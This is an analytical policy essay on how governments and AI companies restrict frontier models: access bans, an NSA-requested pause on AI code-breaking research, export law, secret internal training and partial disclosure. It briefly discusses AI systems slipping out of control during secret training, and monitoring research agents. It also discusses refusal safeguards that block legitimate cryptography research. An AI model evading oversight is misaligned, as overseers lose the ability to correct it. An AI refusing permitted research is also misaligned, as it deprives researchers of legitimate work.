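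Their criticism of the government's evidence was stronger. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter and works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. If that is right, the ban did little to stop attackers. The ban also sorted users by nationality, which is a crude guide to who is dangerous. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could split security teams that include foreign staff and slow their repairs.

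On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was still unavailable. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI restricted access at the administration's request and said such approval should not become the long-term default.

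OpenAI's reasoning was close to the rule about jumps. The company said Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, but gave the model's "broader step change in capabilities" as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. The government had also asked for limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have restricted Sol because of the step change alone.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Such decisions can also leave the government with less information, because its testers rely largely on companies to volunteer unreleased models. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that companies have little reason to cooperate if they think the tests are inaccurate and may lead to drastic action.

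The public may also be learning less from government testers. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models, and cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House was curbing the centre. An intelligence agency could test models just as expertly, but it would probably publish much less.

### The pause in code-breaking research

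On 2 December 2026, citing private disclosures from AI companies, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new standards.

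The government apparently went beyond giving advice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA also asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

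The NSA has disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). According to Grubbs, the agency said it was working with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. This denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one line of research. Officials probably did ask for a pause of some kind, but its scope is unknown.

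VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks the government handled the encryption problem smartly. It may have, since the NSA has the expertise and the companies did report their findings. But outsiders don't know which models the government stopped or why, so they can't judge whether it was right, or whether it wanted to keep a discovery for its own use.

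A pause also prevents defenders from learning how weak their systems are. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports being careful about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research down, arguing that a few laboratories can't contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her argument because it suggests that a third could. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. A spy who steals a finished attack gains far more than one who learns only that an attack might exist, so a laboratory with weak security might do best to wait until it can protect the result.

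Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, is more worried about everyone outside the laboratories. On 8 December Anthropic announced that customers could no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It acknowledged that the safeguards might block some legitimate work, including number theory and the design of new cryptography, but expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That could still be a large share of cryptography research. If one session in 10,000 were cryptography research, 0.006% of all sessions would equal 60% of those sessions.

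According to Grubbs, Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering security clearances for such sensitive research and privileged access for itself to discoveries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including code-breaking, for government institutions and national laboratories. Grubbs fears that independent cryptography would wither under such rules. The rules would also leave the public dependent on the NSA to say which codes are safe, although the agency benefits when other people's codes are weak.

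### What American law protects

American export rules restrict published research less than products or trade secrets. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify research where national security requires control. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The export regulations follow the same principle and generally don't apply to technology from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so.

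A company loses this protection if it keeps a result private. Export rules can then apply to the result, and the company may need a licence to share it, depending on the technology and the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous method can therefore avoid controls that would apply if it withheld the method for safety.

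A January 2025 rule followed the same pattern. It would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The protection for research also doesn't obviously cover commercial services such as access to Fable 5.

Free-speech law sets another limit. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that courts in earlier disputes over encryption recognised software as expression as well as a tool. It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, but accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. The comparison is most convincing for papers and source code, which people write to be read. Courts might treat a model's weights differently because people don't read them for ideas.

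American courts rarely stop a publication in advance, and when they do, the order may not last. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Voluntary review is probably the most that a government could easily get from university researchers. A panel of academics and officials recommended such a review for cryptography in 1981, with researchers sending papers to the NSA for comment before publishing them. A voluntary scheme could catch honest mistakes, but it would not stop a researcher who chose to ignore it.

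### Training in secret

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. Mills reports that in November 2026 people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train them at all. Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees still feared that executives would choose profit.

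Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that companies should not train the most capable systems in secret. If only a company's own staff know what a system can do, very few people can notice that it is slipping out of control, and they all work under the same pressures. Secrecy would also let the few people who direct the system use it to gain power before anyone else could object.

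The formula for the unilateralist's curse also gives the chance that someone will find a flaw in a model, which rises with the number of people who look. If each researcher who studies a model independently has a 2% chance of noticing a subtle flaw, the chance that at least one notices is 33% with 20 researchers and 98% with 200. Since a single mistaken group can publish a dangerous result, it makes sense to let more people examine a model than can release it.

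Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their most important internal test results, let employees describe how they use the models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model in internal use. Critics reply that this would help rivals. The test results would help them raise money and show them which research directions work, and they could train their own models on answers that outside researchers had collected.

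Kokotajlo used to share the worry about rivals but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, and compares secret training to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison is less convincing for rival American companies and developers of open-weight models, which don't have spy networks like the Soviet Union's. But people in the industry and their investors probably know roughly what is going on, and secrecy works best against lawmakers and the public.

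How much a company helps its rivals depends on what it discloses. Rivals probably learn less from a test score now than they did from GPT-3's results in 2020. Giving 10,000 researchers access to a model is riskier, though the company could limit how much each of them uses it and check a sample of what they do.

AI may also make secrets easier to keep. Today hundreds of employees have to know about a large project, and any of them could talk. If AI agents did most of the research, a few scientists could direct thousands of them, and the company could monitor the agents constantly and erase their memories. If an employee raised the alarm, people might doubt them after years of exaggerated claims about AI. Companies would still need customers, investors and huge data centres, which are hard to hide, though from outside a data centre that runs research agents looks much like one that serves the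 public.

### Publishing the result but not the method

Crootof points out that researchers can explain what a system does, and why they are withholding parts of it, without sharing everything. Others can then judge whether the danger is credible. Some kinds of information help the public much more than they help rivals.

| Information | What the public gains | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and failed safeguards | Evidence of whether the company is in control | Very little |
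| Reasons for withholding, and what would end it | Claims that people can check later | Very little |
| Test results and the lead over the public trend | Time to prepare | Proof that the result is possible |
| How much AI speeds up the company's research | Warning that progress may accelerate | Encouragement to do the same |
| Method, data and weights | The chance to check everything | The means to copy the result |

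Publication is easiest to justify for the first two rows, though it can embarrass a company. Restriction makes most sense for the last row. For the two in between, the decision depends on how surprising the result is.

The encryption weaknesses were a hard test of this approach. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods. The public could still act, because the new encryption standards were ready and organisations could adopt them without understanding the flaw. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an outsider, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also called the discovery new and valid after the NSA had briefed the centre.

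But the information came out in pieces. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The companies' statement did not name the affected systems. Two days later, the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used method, as an area of concern. A single announcement of the severity, the affected systems and the recommended repair would have been more useful, although naming the systems would also have told attackers where to look.

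Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. A date could help a rival work out how capable a model needs to be to find the same weaknesses. It would also show how long the companies and the government knew about the problem before they warned anyone. VandeHei's report that they had been talking since the summer suggests a delay of several months. The companies could give the dates to an independent auditor now and publish them once most systems have moved to the new standards.
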